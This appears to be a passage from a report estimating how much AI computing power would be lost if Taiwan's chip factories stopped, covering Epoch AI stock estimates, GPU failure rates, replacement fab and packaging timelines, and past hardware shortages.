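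Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the company's revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It divides the rest among chip models, mostly using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For an H100 or H200 sold in 2025, it assumes a price between $22,000 and $30,000. It then converts the chip counts into H100e and adds up all the quarters since 2022.

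Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, the largest supplier, are fairly close to figures Jensen Huang gave in late 2025. Huang said Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100) and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's figures would add roughly 0.9 million H100 equivalents, or about 5% of the world total at the time.

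The estimates for other companies are less certain. Epoch AI infers Google's purchases from Broadcom's revenue and the cost of making a TPU, and it combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. Its 90% intervals for a single chip model in a single quarter usually span a factor of about two. Some errors cancel out in the total, but a wrong assumption about prices would skew the estimates for many quarters in the same direction. The total could plausibly be off by 10 or 20%.

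Epoch AI also leaves out some smaller chipmakers and does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. Not subtracting these chips makes little difference while the stock is growing this fast, because at 2.5-fold annual growth, 84% of the stock is less than two years old. Even if 9% of working chips had failed every year, the total would be only about 10% too high. Failures would matter more after a halt, because no new chips would be arriving to offset them.

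### How fast the stock has been growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had earlier reported growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. Both figures are based on the computing power of chips sold each quarter, although Epoch AI presented the earlier one as growth in total capacity. The earlier figure is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the capacity added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year.

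The newer figure is the better guide to how much computing power a halt would take away. The industry is now far too large to repeat the surge of 2023, and 2.5 is slightly below the 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 that Epoch AI gave for the longer period. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

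The stock of installed compute can grow at a different rate from deliveries. After a surge in deliveries, the stock grows faster than deliveries for a while, because chips from before the surge make up so little of it. This happened in 2025, when the stock tripled and newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. If deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock should grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its growth should then settle near 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over the latest year fits this pattern. Using 2.5 for the stock is therefore a reasonable simplification, though it slightly understates present growth.

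### The arithmetic of a stop

Let K be the installed base on the day deliveries stop. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, it was K ÷ 2.5, or 0.4K, a year earlier. The last year's deliveries were therefore:

K − 0.4K = 0.6K

If the stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, chips added in the past year provide 60% of it. If deliveries then stop and no chips fail, the stock stays the same size. With continued growth, it would have been 2.5 times as large after one year and 6.25 times as large after two, so the actual stock would be 40% of its trend level after one year and 16% after two.

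The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth before the stop | Last year's deliveries as a share of the stock | Stock as a share of trend after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 30% | 9% | 3% |

These percentages compare stocks at a single moment. Developers also care about the total computation they can do over a year, which falls by less because the gap grows gradually. If developers had expected 2.5-fold annual growth, a frozen stock could do about 61% of the computation they expected in the first year, and about 35% over the first two years together.

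Even if the stock of AI chips stopped growing, it would still be very large by past standards. If the stock had always grown at this rate and the chips had always run at the same intensity, the stock at the time of the stop would need about 13 months to repeat all the computation AI chips had ever done. This supports the argument for a smaller slowdown, at least for capabilities that do not need a much larger stock than today's.

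Some supply would probably continue. Suppose it stays at 10% of normal output. On the day of the stop, chips are arriving at a yearly rate of about 0.92K (K multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2.5). This is higher than the 0.6K delivered over the previous year because deliveries were rising throughout that year. Ten percent of 0.92K adds about 0.09K to the stock each year. The stock would then be at 44% of trend after one year and 19% after two, compared with 40% and 16% if deliveries stopped completely.

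Ten percent is a round number for illustration. Huawei's chips, which do not depend on Taiwan's fabs, made up about 4% of the computing power sold in 2025, judging from Epoch AI's quarterly table. Residual supply would help more if it grew. If it started at 10% and grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock of computing power would be at 24% of trend after two years.

The calculation assumes that deliveries stop on a single day, that growth was smooth until then, and that an H100e of old chips is as useful as an H100e of new ones. It also leaves out chips that owners have received but not installed. Assuming a three-month lag between delivery and operation, installing them all at the end of 2025 would have raised the compute in operation by a quarter, from 16 million to 20 million H100e. Compute in use could therefore keep rising for the first few months after deliveries stop.

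The assumption about old and new chips probably understates the effect of a halt on some uses. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its agentic index includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. If agentic capacity would otherwise have kept growing at that pace, a one-year halt would leave it at about 22% of the expected level. That pace is based on a single year, though, and may not last.

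The most doubtful assumption is that the trend would have continued if deliveries had not stopped. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. Together these rates imply that deliveries of computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Five more years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply deliveries by almost 100, and even with cheaper chips, that would require annual spending of around a quarter of today's world output. The comparison with trend is therefore fairly informative for one or two years but nearly meaningless for five. After five years, the share of the original stock that still works is a more useful measure.

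An individual developer's computing power can also grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If deliveries stopped and OpenAI's share of the world's chips stayed fixed, after a year it would have 25% of the compute it would have had if that growth had continued.

### How long the chips last

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts often confuse physical failure, accounting depreciation and economic obsolescence. Companies depreciate servers by spreading their price over an assumed life, which large cloud companies have mostly set at five or six years, but a fully depreciated chip can keep working as before. A chip becomes economically obsolete when it still works but its owner would earn more by using its electricity and floor space for a newer one. If deliveries stopped, only physical failure would necessarily reduce the available computing power.

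The most widely quoted failure data come from Meta, which described the training of its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The run used 16,384 H100s. During a 54-day period it suffered 419 unplanned interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 interruptions had meant the loss of one GPU, the yearly failure rate would be:

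(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

Counting all 419 interruptions would give 17%, but many of the others came from software, cables or other parts of the servers.

Even 9% probably overstates the permanent loss. An interruption means that the training run stopped, and the GPU that caused it may work again after a restart or repair. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work from Meta's engineers, because software handled the rest. The cluster was also fairly new, and electronic equipment often fails more in its first months, when manufacturing defects show up. But 54 days is too short to show whether GPUs start to wear out after five or six years, so the rate could be too low for old chips.

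Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, doubts the claim that heavily used GPUs last only two or three years. He traced it to a post by an anonymous technology investor, who quoted an unnamed AI architect at Google as saying that a constantly busy GPU would last "three years at most". The quote apparently came from a paid interview, and Goedecke notes that people who sell such interviews have an incentive to sound confident. He also thinks that someone who knew Google's actual failure rates would probably have given them.

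Statements from Google and Amazon suggest that chips last longer. Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server built on the A100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020. These are the companies' own claims, and neither gives a failure rate. Goedecke acknowledges that Amazon could have kept its servers running by replacing dead GPUs with spares.

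The best long-term data that Goedecke cites are from Titan, a supercomputer that operated from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered its cabinets from below, so the GPUs at the bottom stayed coolest. Over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom section survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in that section's lowest positions still worked, but only a little over 60% of those in its highest positions did. These figures imply yearly losses of just under 2% in the lowest positions and about 8% in the highest. Goedecke also cites an online commenter who reported that a university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year.

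Titan's GPUs are an imperfect guide to Nvidia's current ones, which run different workloads and use much more power. An A100 is rated at 400 watts and a B300 at 1,400. Still, most of this evidence fits a yearly loss of 2 to 9%, and it does not fit a universal three-year limit on GPU life.

Developers stop using chips for the most demanding work well before the chips fail. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for training frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute when published. For five commercial designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Epoch excluded designs used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use them again. For a wider set of notable models, the median was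 2.1 years, partly because some of those models were trained on chips that few developers ever used.

Epoch AI counted the 3.9 years from the release of a chip design, so the figure is not the working life of an individual chip. Nvidia kept selling H100s for about three years after their release, and a GPU bought late in that period has much less time in frontier training before its design drops out. The median is also based on only five designs, so it could change a good deal when the next few drop out.

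### Why a halt would end obsolescence but not failure

Chip designs drop out of frontier training mainly because better ones arrive. Goedecke writes that a B100 reportedly does five times as much work as an A100 for twice the power, so a data center with limited electricity can do more computing if it replaces its A100s. The operators of the Titan supercomputer shut it down for a similar reason, although they could have kept it running.

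If no new chips arrived, owners would have little reason to retire old ones. Developers would have to train their next models on the chips they already had, so a design could stay in frontier training far longer than 3.9 years. Old chips, including any that owners had switched off to make room, could use the power and cooling meant for future ones. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, while new chips were arriving in record quantities, and a halt would probably push it much higher.

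GPUs would continue to fail, and repairs would get harder. The owner of a broken GPU can normally get a replacement from the manufacturer, but during a halt, replacements would have to come from inventory or from other machines. High-bandwidth memory makes this worse because a data center cannot simply replace a failed stack in the package, so a memory failure can make an otherwise working processor useless.

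Failures in network equipment could also make working GPUs unusable. Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs to exchange data constantly through switches, and a broken switch can cut off many GPUs at once. Meta attributed 35 of its 419 interruptions to network switches and cables. TSMC makes the most advanced switch chips for Nvidia and Broadcom. Fans, pumps, ordinary cables and power supplies would be easier to replace because many companies outside Taiwan make them.

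Owners could take parts from broken servers to repair others. Eight H100s often share a server. If 5% of GPUs had failed at random, about a third of those servers would have lost at least one, and technicians could move working GPUs between servers to make complete sets of eight. Most Blackwell GPUs are in racks of 72, and at the same failure rate almost every rack would have at least one failed GPU. A rack can run with some GPUs missing, but software that expects a full set may have to leave some working GPUs idle.

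Large owners would handle repairs better than small ones, because they have more machines to take parts from. The five cloud companies that own most of the world's AI compute could also sacrifice their oldest chips to keep newer ones running. But an A100 cannot replace a Blackwell GPU, so even a very large fleet would run short of some parts.

Hardware failures also interrupt training. At the failure rate in Meta's run, a training run on eight times as many GPUs would stop about every 23 minutes. Developers can limit the lost time by saving their progress often and keeping spare servers ready, but the spares would have to come from the existing stock. As the hardware aged, the compute available for a large training run could therefore fall somewhat faster than the number of working chips.

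### Adding failures to the arithmetic

If a fraction f of the working chips fails permanently each year and no replacements arrive, the stock after t years is:

working stock = K × (1 − f)^t

The table below compares yearly losses of 2% and 9% with two cases in which every chip fails at a fixed age. It assumes that the stock grew 2.5-fold a year before deliveries stopped.

| Assumption | Working after one year | After two years | After three years | After five years |
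|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fail each year | 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 9% fail each year | 91% | 83% | 75% | 62% |
| Every chip fails at age six | 99% | 98% | 94% | 60% |
| Every chip fails at age three | 90% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

If the claim of a three-year life is right, little computing power would be lost in the first year, because most of the chips would be less than a year old when deliveries stopped. Those chips would all reach the limit in the third year. Real chips would fail at many different ages, so the loss would be more gradual than in the fixed-age cases. Evidence about older chips still matters for a long halt, because so many chips are nearly the same age that any wear-out would affect a large part of the stock at about the same time.

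For the first two years, the lost deliveries would matter far more than chip failures. If 9% of the stock failed each year, the stock would be at 36% of trend after one year instead of 40%, and at 13% after two years instead of 16%. When the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, normal deliveries add 9% in about five weeks, so failures would put the world about five weeks further behind for each year of the halt, on top of the year lost to missing deliveries.

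Starting from 40 million H100e, a 9% yearly loss would leave about 36 million after one year, 33 million after two and 25 million after five. With a 2% yearly loss, 36 million would still be working after five years. Even 25 million is more than chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. These estimates assume that owners could keep the surrounding equipment running and that the chips would not begin to wear out much faster.

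A small remaining supply of chips could prevent most of this decline. Ten percent of normal deliveries would add about 9% of the original stock each year, almost exactly replacing a 9% yearly loss. If the yearly loss were 2%, the stock would grow by about 7% in the first year. Even if Taiwan's output were lost permanently, a modest supply from elsewhere could therefore keep the world's AI computing power level, provided the new chips went to data centers that could use them. Factories outside Taiwan would have to deliver many times as much to restore growth to anywhere near the old rate.

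## How quickly other factories could replace the lost chips

Factories outside Taiwan already make roughly as many leading-edge wafers as AI chips require. But they make those wafers for other products, mostly with processes that few current accelerators use, and hardly anyone outside Taiwan could package the chips.

### Wafers outside Taiwan

In the first half of 2026, TSMC started nearly 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 50,000 to 60,000 at 2 nm, according to press reports summarized in TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). Sources expected 3 nm to reach about 180,000 and 2 nm about 80,000 by early in the fourth quarter. The 5 nm volume has to be estimated from revenue. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), 5 nm accounted for 33% of wafer revenue and 3 nm for 30%. Since 5 nm wafers are cheaper, TSMC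 probably makes at least 150,000 of them a month. That puts its leading-edge output at about 400,000 wafers a month.

If TSMC has 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity, its competitors, mainly Samsung and Intel, can together make about 45,000 wafers a month. TSMC's share is uncertain (85 to 95%), so the figure could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000.

TSMC's own contribution from Arizona is small. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites*, published before the first fab there opened, reported that the fab would start at 10,000 wafers a month and reach 20,000 at full capacity. Chen reported in July 2026 that production was still ramping up. At full capacity, the fab would make 240,000 wafers a year, about 1.4% of TSMC's total capacity, which the company puts at over 17 million wafers in 2025, including those made with old processes. All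 six of TSMC's largest fabs are in Taiwan.

The four big American AI chip designers would use about 45,000 leading-edge wafers a month today if their share were still the 11% that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025. Their share has probably risen, because AI chips are moving to 3 nm and demand for them is growing faster than demand for phones, so 90,000 is also possible. The calculations below use 70,000. TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung and Intel together can make perhaps 55,000 to 65,000 a month.

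Announced capacity is much larger, and most of it has no firm date:

- **TSMC Arizona.** The building for the second fab, which will make 3 nm chips, is complete. TSMC is installing the machines and has moved the start of production up to the third quarter of 2027, as 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports from the company's October call. Machines for the third fab are due in September 2027, and the fourth is at the site-preparation stage. The site could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* gives the long-run aim as at least 100,000 wafers a month, without a date.
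- **Intel.** Fab 52 in Arizona should make about 40,000 wafers a month once it is fully ramped, according to TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (2025). In December 2025 part of it stood unused because yields were still too low. A second Arizona plant, Fab 62, should be ready around 2028.
- **Samsung.** Besides its lines in Korea, Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two factories in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is the first major customer, according to Jacobs.
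- **Japan.** TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at its second Japanese fab from 2028. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, is also aiming for 2 nm production but doesn't yet make chips in volume, so it doesn't count toward supply on day one.

Even with all the American projects, Jacobs expects the United States to make only about 10% of the world's semiconductors by 2030.

### Supply on the first day

Wafer counts greatly overstate how many AI chips would be available in the first months. Nvidia's Arizona wafers could not be packaged, and Samsung and Intel would keep producing phone chips, PC processors and other products already under contract. Deliveries of newly made AI accelerators from outside Taiwan and China would therefore fall close to zero once stocks and packages in transit ran out. Huawei would add about 4% of normal computing power.

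Supply could recover somewhat within the first year if Intel and others packaged the Arizona wafers. TSMC does about 90% of this kind of advanced packaging, so at most a tenth of normal capacity would survive. The share is probably lower, because some of the other packaging companies are also Taiwanese. CFR notes that AMD's new AI system relies on two of them, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware. A reasonable estimate is that 5 to 10% of packaging capacity would survive.

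### The steps to a replacement chip

Chipmakers rarely publish how long redesign, mask-making and production of the first chips each take, so the table combines their statements about longer parts of the process with estimates for the rest.

| Step | Likely duration | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Move other products off lines that already make AI chips | 3–4 months | At once |
| Redesign an accelerator for another foundry | 1–3 years | At once |
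| Make masks and first chips | 6–12 months (estimate) | After the redesign |
| Raise yield and output | 1–2 years | After the first chips |
| Build a packaging plant | About 3 years, less in an existing building | At once |
| Move server assembly | Up to a year (estimate) | At once |
| Build and equip a fab | 2–3 years, then 1–2 years to ramp up | At once |

Clearing other chips from existing lines is the quickest step, but it helps only where a line already makes a suitable AI chip. Apple, AMD and Qualcomm share TSMC's first Arizona fab with Nvidia. If Apple gave up its wafers there, Nvidia could use them to make more Blackwell chips, which would be ready about three months later. At Samsung and Intel, Nvidia would have no finished design ready to replace the phone chips. Phones brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but most of those wafers come from Taiwan, so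 losing Taiwan would leave far less phone production to displace than that figure suggests.

**Redesign.** Designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer even with a familiar foundry. Getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, according to *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers now start working with the company at least two to three years before production.

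Wei went further in July, when an analyst asked whether customers might leave for Samsung or Intel. He said that learning a foundry's technology, making test chips, preparing capacity and ramping up production took about five years. He had an incentive to make leaving sound slow, and his estimate includes the time needed to build capacity. In an emergency, designers could port an existing accelerator and accept worse performance, which might shorten the redesign to a year or two. Companies that already work with a second foundry would have a head start. Tesla has its order with Samsung, and Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and collaborate with it on AI chips.

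Once the design is ready, turning the first wafers into finished accelerators takes about 23 weeks. Engineers can find some faults earlier by testing the wafers before packaging. A serious fault requires new masks and about three more months in the fab, and complicated chips often need more than one attempt.

Ramping up a new fab takes one to two years, according to TSMC CEO C.C. Wei in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC's Arizona fab fits this estimate, since it began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024 and Wei said in January 2026 that its defect rate was almost equal to Taiwan's. In December 2025, Intel did not expect to reach world-class yields on 18A, its newest process, until early 2027.

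TSMC can add capacity much faster. Its 2 nm output was 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and could reach nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). An increase of 60,000 wafers a month would nearly cover everything the AI industry needs. But TSMC is ramping up five 2 nm fabs at once, all in Taiwan and close to its research staff, and no competitor has that many leading-edge fabs ready to fill.

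Packaging is already in short supply. In July Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing technology, EMIB-T, because it would take some of the load off TSMC. EMIB is Intel's method of joining chips through small silicon bridges in the package, while TSMC's CoWoS uses a larger silicon layer. An accelerator designed for one method needs a new package design to use the other.

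In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant, which it plans to open by 2029. That is about three years, as long as a fab takes to build. An emergency program could probably be faster, because packaging machines are simpler than those that print circuits and companies could install them in existing buildings.

**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the easiest part to get at first. Epoch AI expects the present shortage to last through 2027, but losing Taiwan's factories would turn it into a surplus. The newest stacks are an exception, because each sits on a logic chip called a base die, and TSMC lists HBM base dies among the products it makes at 3 nm. Memory makers would have to keep producing older types or find another foundry for the base die.

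Server assembly lines need less specialized equipment than fabs, and many Taiwanese server makers have plants in other countries. Moving the work still done in Taiwan could take months, because a missing connector or cooling part can delay a whole rack, but the move would be finished long before redesigned chips arrived in volume.

Most of these steps can happen at the same time, but redesigning a chip, producing the first ones and raising yield must happen in order. Together, those three steps take two and a half to six years, and the lower end assumes that nearly everything works the first time. Packaging would therefore limit how quickly Arizona could supply the chips it can already make, while the redesign sequence would limit how quickly Samsung and Intel could supply replacements. From about the third year, total output would depend mainly on how many fabs were ready.

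### New fabs and their machines

Wei repeats that a new fab takes three to five years, with two to three years to build it and another one to two to ramp up production. Much of that time can come after the building is finished. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was finished by January 2026, but production will start in the third quarter of 2027, even after TSMC brought the date forward. A manufacturer that already had an empty building would therefore save perhaps half of the total time.

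If the third Arizona fab took as long as the second to begin production after its machines arrived, it would start in the second half of 2028. Tom's Hardware expects at least one of the 2 nm fabs there by early 2029, provided TSMC gets its equipment on time.

Equipment might be easier to get than in a normal boom, because ASML and other toolmakers could send machines intended for the lost Taiwanese sites to Arizona, Korea or Texas. TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and it has nearly 25 projects under way worldwide. Over the next few years it plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to 张. Intel could use some of the redirected machines quickly, since its Fab 52 reportedly had four extreme-ultraviolet machines in December 2025 and the company plans at least 15.

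The redirected machines would need clean rooms, power and trained staff, and they would suit some processes better than others. Every foundry would want them. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML plans to expand its capacity for 2028, which is too late to help much of an emergency effort. Money would be a smaller constraint than time, since a leading-edge 2 nm fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion and the largest cloud companies spend several times that each year.

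Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a chip plant for his own companies, might add another site. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity there and insists on running any such factory itself. It is also considering building its own fabs in Texas. Neither plan would add chips soon, and both would require TSMC to still have engineers to send.

### Whether Arizona could run alone

The first Arizona fab's low defect rate suggests that its workforce can make 4 nm chips well. It is weaker evidence that the workforce could keep doing so without support from Taiwan. Some of the necessary knowledge may be held by engineers on assignment from Taiwan, or by specialists there who help when a machine or a process step goes wrong. Eric Breckenfeld's argument that skilled workers are harder to replace than buildings applies to Arizona too, though less strongly, because the fab has been in production for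 almost two years.

Materials are a more immediate problem. TechPowerUp's report attributed much of the Arizona site's roughly 30% higher running cost to tariffs and transport for materials imported from Taiwan. But TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in April that the company buys specialty chemicals and gases from several suppliers in different regions and keeps safety stocks. Arizona could probably run on stocks for a while and then find other suppliers for most materials. However, a fab has to test a new supplier's product before using it, so even one chemical without a qualified substitute could stop production.

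The loss of TSMC's research operations in Taiwan would matter later, as Arizona moved to newer processes. TSMC starts new processes in Taiwan because their production needs "tight integration with R&D operations", Wei said in April. Arizona could keep making 4 nm chips without the Taiwanese laboratories, and the second fab could probably start 3 nm production if enough people who know the process were already there. The 2 nm fabs would be affected more. TSMC intends to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below in Arizona once the site is complete, but that plan depends on research staff in Taiwan passing on each new process.

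Labor and water shortages already limit expansion in the United States, according to CFR. If Taiwan's factories were lost, Arizona's would probably keep running, with reduced output for some months, and expand more slowly than planned. That output would be much better than none, but only if someone could package the wafers.

### The TSMC brake

Stratechery argues that TSMC is already holding AI back, even without a war. TSMC's investment was roughly flat after 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024, as ChatGPT set off a rush for AI chips. The fabs it didn't start building then would be supplying chips now. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all reported in late 2025 that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply, and cloud companies told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips.

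The essay calls this the "TSMC brake" and attributes it to who bears the risk. TSMC has to pay for its fabs whether or not orders arrive, so it would rather build too few than too many. Cloud companies then lose sales, but those losses are harder to see than a half-empty fab. The essay concludes that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC build faster, and that customers are unlikely to pay for a second supplier just as insurance against a war.

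TSMC has a fair reason for investing cautiously. Wei said in July that his customers' combined forecasts exceed true demand, and a company that built enough to meet them all could ruin itself. TSMC has also become less cautious since the essay appeared in early 2026. It then planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year and has since raised this by about $8 billion. Goldman Sachs and UBS expect it to invest $85 billion and $90 billion, respectively, in 2027. But new investment still takes years to increase output. Wei said that the 2026 investment would add almost nothing to supply that year and a little in 2027, and that he was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

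After a loss, other chipmakers would face the same lead time. New fabs funded in the first month would produce few chips before the third year. Until then, other foundries could use only fabs that were already built or committed to before the loss, and few of those are outside Taiwan because AI companies gave their orders to TSMC. TSMC has faster ways to raise output, such as converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm, but they mostly depend on its fabs in Taiwan.

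### A low and a high path

The author calculated the paths below, which assume a permanent loss in late 2026. They show how fast new AI computing power would arrive, as a share of the rate just before the loss. Wafers or packaging limit each year's supply, whichever would allow less. Both paths leave out Huawei and assume that gains from newer designs offset losses from less suitable processes, so that a wafer yields as much computing power as before.

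The high path uses these inputs:

- Surviving packaging can handle 10% of the pre-loss level, and capacity doubles every year. American designers' spending on chip components more than doubled in 2025, so the supply chain has recently grown about this fast.
- Arizona has 20,000 wafers a month after one year and 40,000 after two, all of them for AI chips.
- After three years, redesigned accelerators are in production at Samsung and Intel. Arizona, Japan, Samsung and Intel together make 145,000 wafers a month, rising to 225,000 after five years, and AI chips get half.

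The low path is less favorable throughout:

- Surviving packaging can handle 5%. It doesn't grow in the first year and doubles every year after that.
- Arizona makes 10,000 wafers a month after one year and 20,000 after two, and AI chips get a third.
- AI chips get the same third of 65,000 wafers from Arizona, Samsung and Intel after three years, and of 125,000 after five.

| Years after the loss | Low path: wafers allow | Low path: packaging allows | **Low path: supply** | High path: wafers allow | High path: packaging allows | **High path: supply** |
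|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% | **5%** | 30% | 20% | **20%** |
| Two | 10% | 10% | **10%** | 55% | 40% | **40%** |
| Three | 30% | 20% | **20%** | 105% | 80% | **80%** |
| Five | 60% | 80% | **60%** | 160% | 320% | **160%** |

The wafer totals for later years are the least certain inputs. They are based on the assumptions that each new Arizona fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC's usual capacity for one section of a fab, and that Intel's Fab 62 has the same capacity as Fab 52. Another assumption is that AI chips used 70,000 wafers a month before the loss. If they used 90,000, the first three years of the high path would be the same, because packaging would still be the limit. Supply after five years would be about 125% on the high path and 46% on the low path.

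Faster packaging would make more difference. If packaging never limited supply, supply on the high path would reach 30%, 55% and 105% after one, two and three years. If each new packaging plant took three years, as in TSMC's plan for Arizona, supply would stay at or below 10% until the third year. Building packaging plants outside Taiwan before a loss could therefore raise supply a lot in the first few years after it, and would cost far less than building fabs.

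Deliveries return to the pre-loss rate after about three and a half years on the high path and about seven on the low path. The claim that rivals would need years is right in both cases, even with unlimited packaging. The more optimistic claim, that other firms could catch up within 20 months, could be true if catching up means making a first working chip. By then, only about a third of the lost supply has been recovered on the high path and about 8% on the low path.

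The true outcome could still fall outside this range. Supply would fall below the low path if the war also stopped Korean factories, or if Samsung and Intel turned out to need Taiwanese inputs that nobody else makes, as the ChinaTalk newsletter says they do. Supply could rise above the high path if AI chips got nearly all leading-edge wafers, leaving few for phones and computers.

Even if deliveries returned to their old rate, AI compute would remain below its old trend, because deliveries would have kept growing without the loss. In the first three years, the low path would add about 23% of the installed base at the time of the loss. That would roughly replace the chips that failed at a 9% yearly rate, leaving the world with about as much AI computing power as on the day of the loss. The high path would add about 90%, and with few failures the installed base would nearly double. Without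 the loss, growth of 2.5-fold a year would have made it almost 16 times as large.

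## What past chip and hardware shortages show

Earlier losses of chip and hardware production were much smaller than the loss of Taiwan's factories would be. Factories that had stopped usually returned to full output within three months to a year, although prices sometimes took about two years to return to normal. The length of a shortage depended less on the share of output lost than on whether other manufacturers could make the same product and had spare capacity.

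### Seven shortages on the same measures

On July 4, 1993, an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made 60% of the world's cresol epoxy resin, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic*. Chipmakers used the resin for the black plastic cases around memory chips. The fire damaged only part of one building, and the plant restarted fairly quickly, which limited the harm to the electronics industry, according to the Japanese Failure Knowledge Database's *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an online essay about weak points in chip production, reports that repairs took a little over four months.

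Floods in Thailand in October 2011 cut the world's capacity to make hard drives by about a quarter, according to CDRinfo's *HDD Prices Remain High Despite Industry Recovery From Flood* (2012). IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* describes how water covered one Western Digital factory and the roads around it for more than a month. The company restarted a flooded plant in December, but others needed until March.

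The Japanese chipmaker Renesas lost production at its Naka plant twice. In March 2011, the plant made 20% of the world's automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that run functions such as fuel injection. An earthquake that month collapsed walls and ceilings and broke hundreds of precision machines, according to Matsuo (2015), *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*. In March 2021, a fire stopped a different production line at the same site.

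Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 halted two companies that together made 45 to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to a Reuters report cited by the South China Morning Post. Neon goes into the lasers of many machines that print circuits onto wafers.

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the memory shortage that began in 2025 came from demand outgrowing factories that were still running, rather than from the loss of factories. Iran's effective blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 may become another useful case. So far, The Straits Times has cited it as a warning about Taiwan but has given no figures for lost chip supplies, prices or recovery.

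In the table, a dash marks a measure that doesn't apply or for which there is no reliable figure.

| Shortage | World output lost | Outage | Price change | How buyers coped | Full output after | Old prices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy resin, 1993 | 60% | About 4 months | Memory chips up 128% in four weeks | Stocks, rival resin makers | — | — |
| Hard drives, 2011 | About 25% | 2–5 months | Average drive up 29% | Other brands, external drives | About a year | About two years |
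| Naka earthquake, 2011 | 20% of automotive microcontrollers | Just under 3 months | — | Stocks, other fabs, fewer cars | 6–7 months (company forecast) | — |
| Naka fire, 2021 | Part of Renesas's 19% of microcontrollers | 1 month | — | Other production lines | 3 months; shipments 4 months (forecast) | — |
| Chips, 2020–22 | None at the start | — | — | Stocks, fewer cars | — | — |
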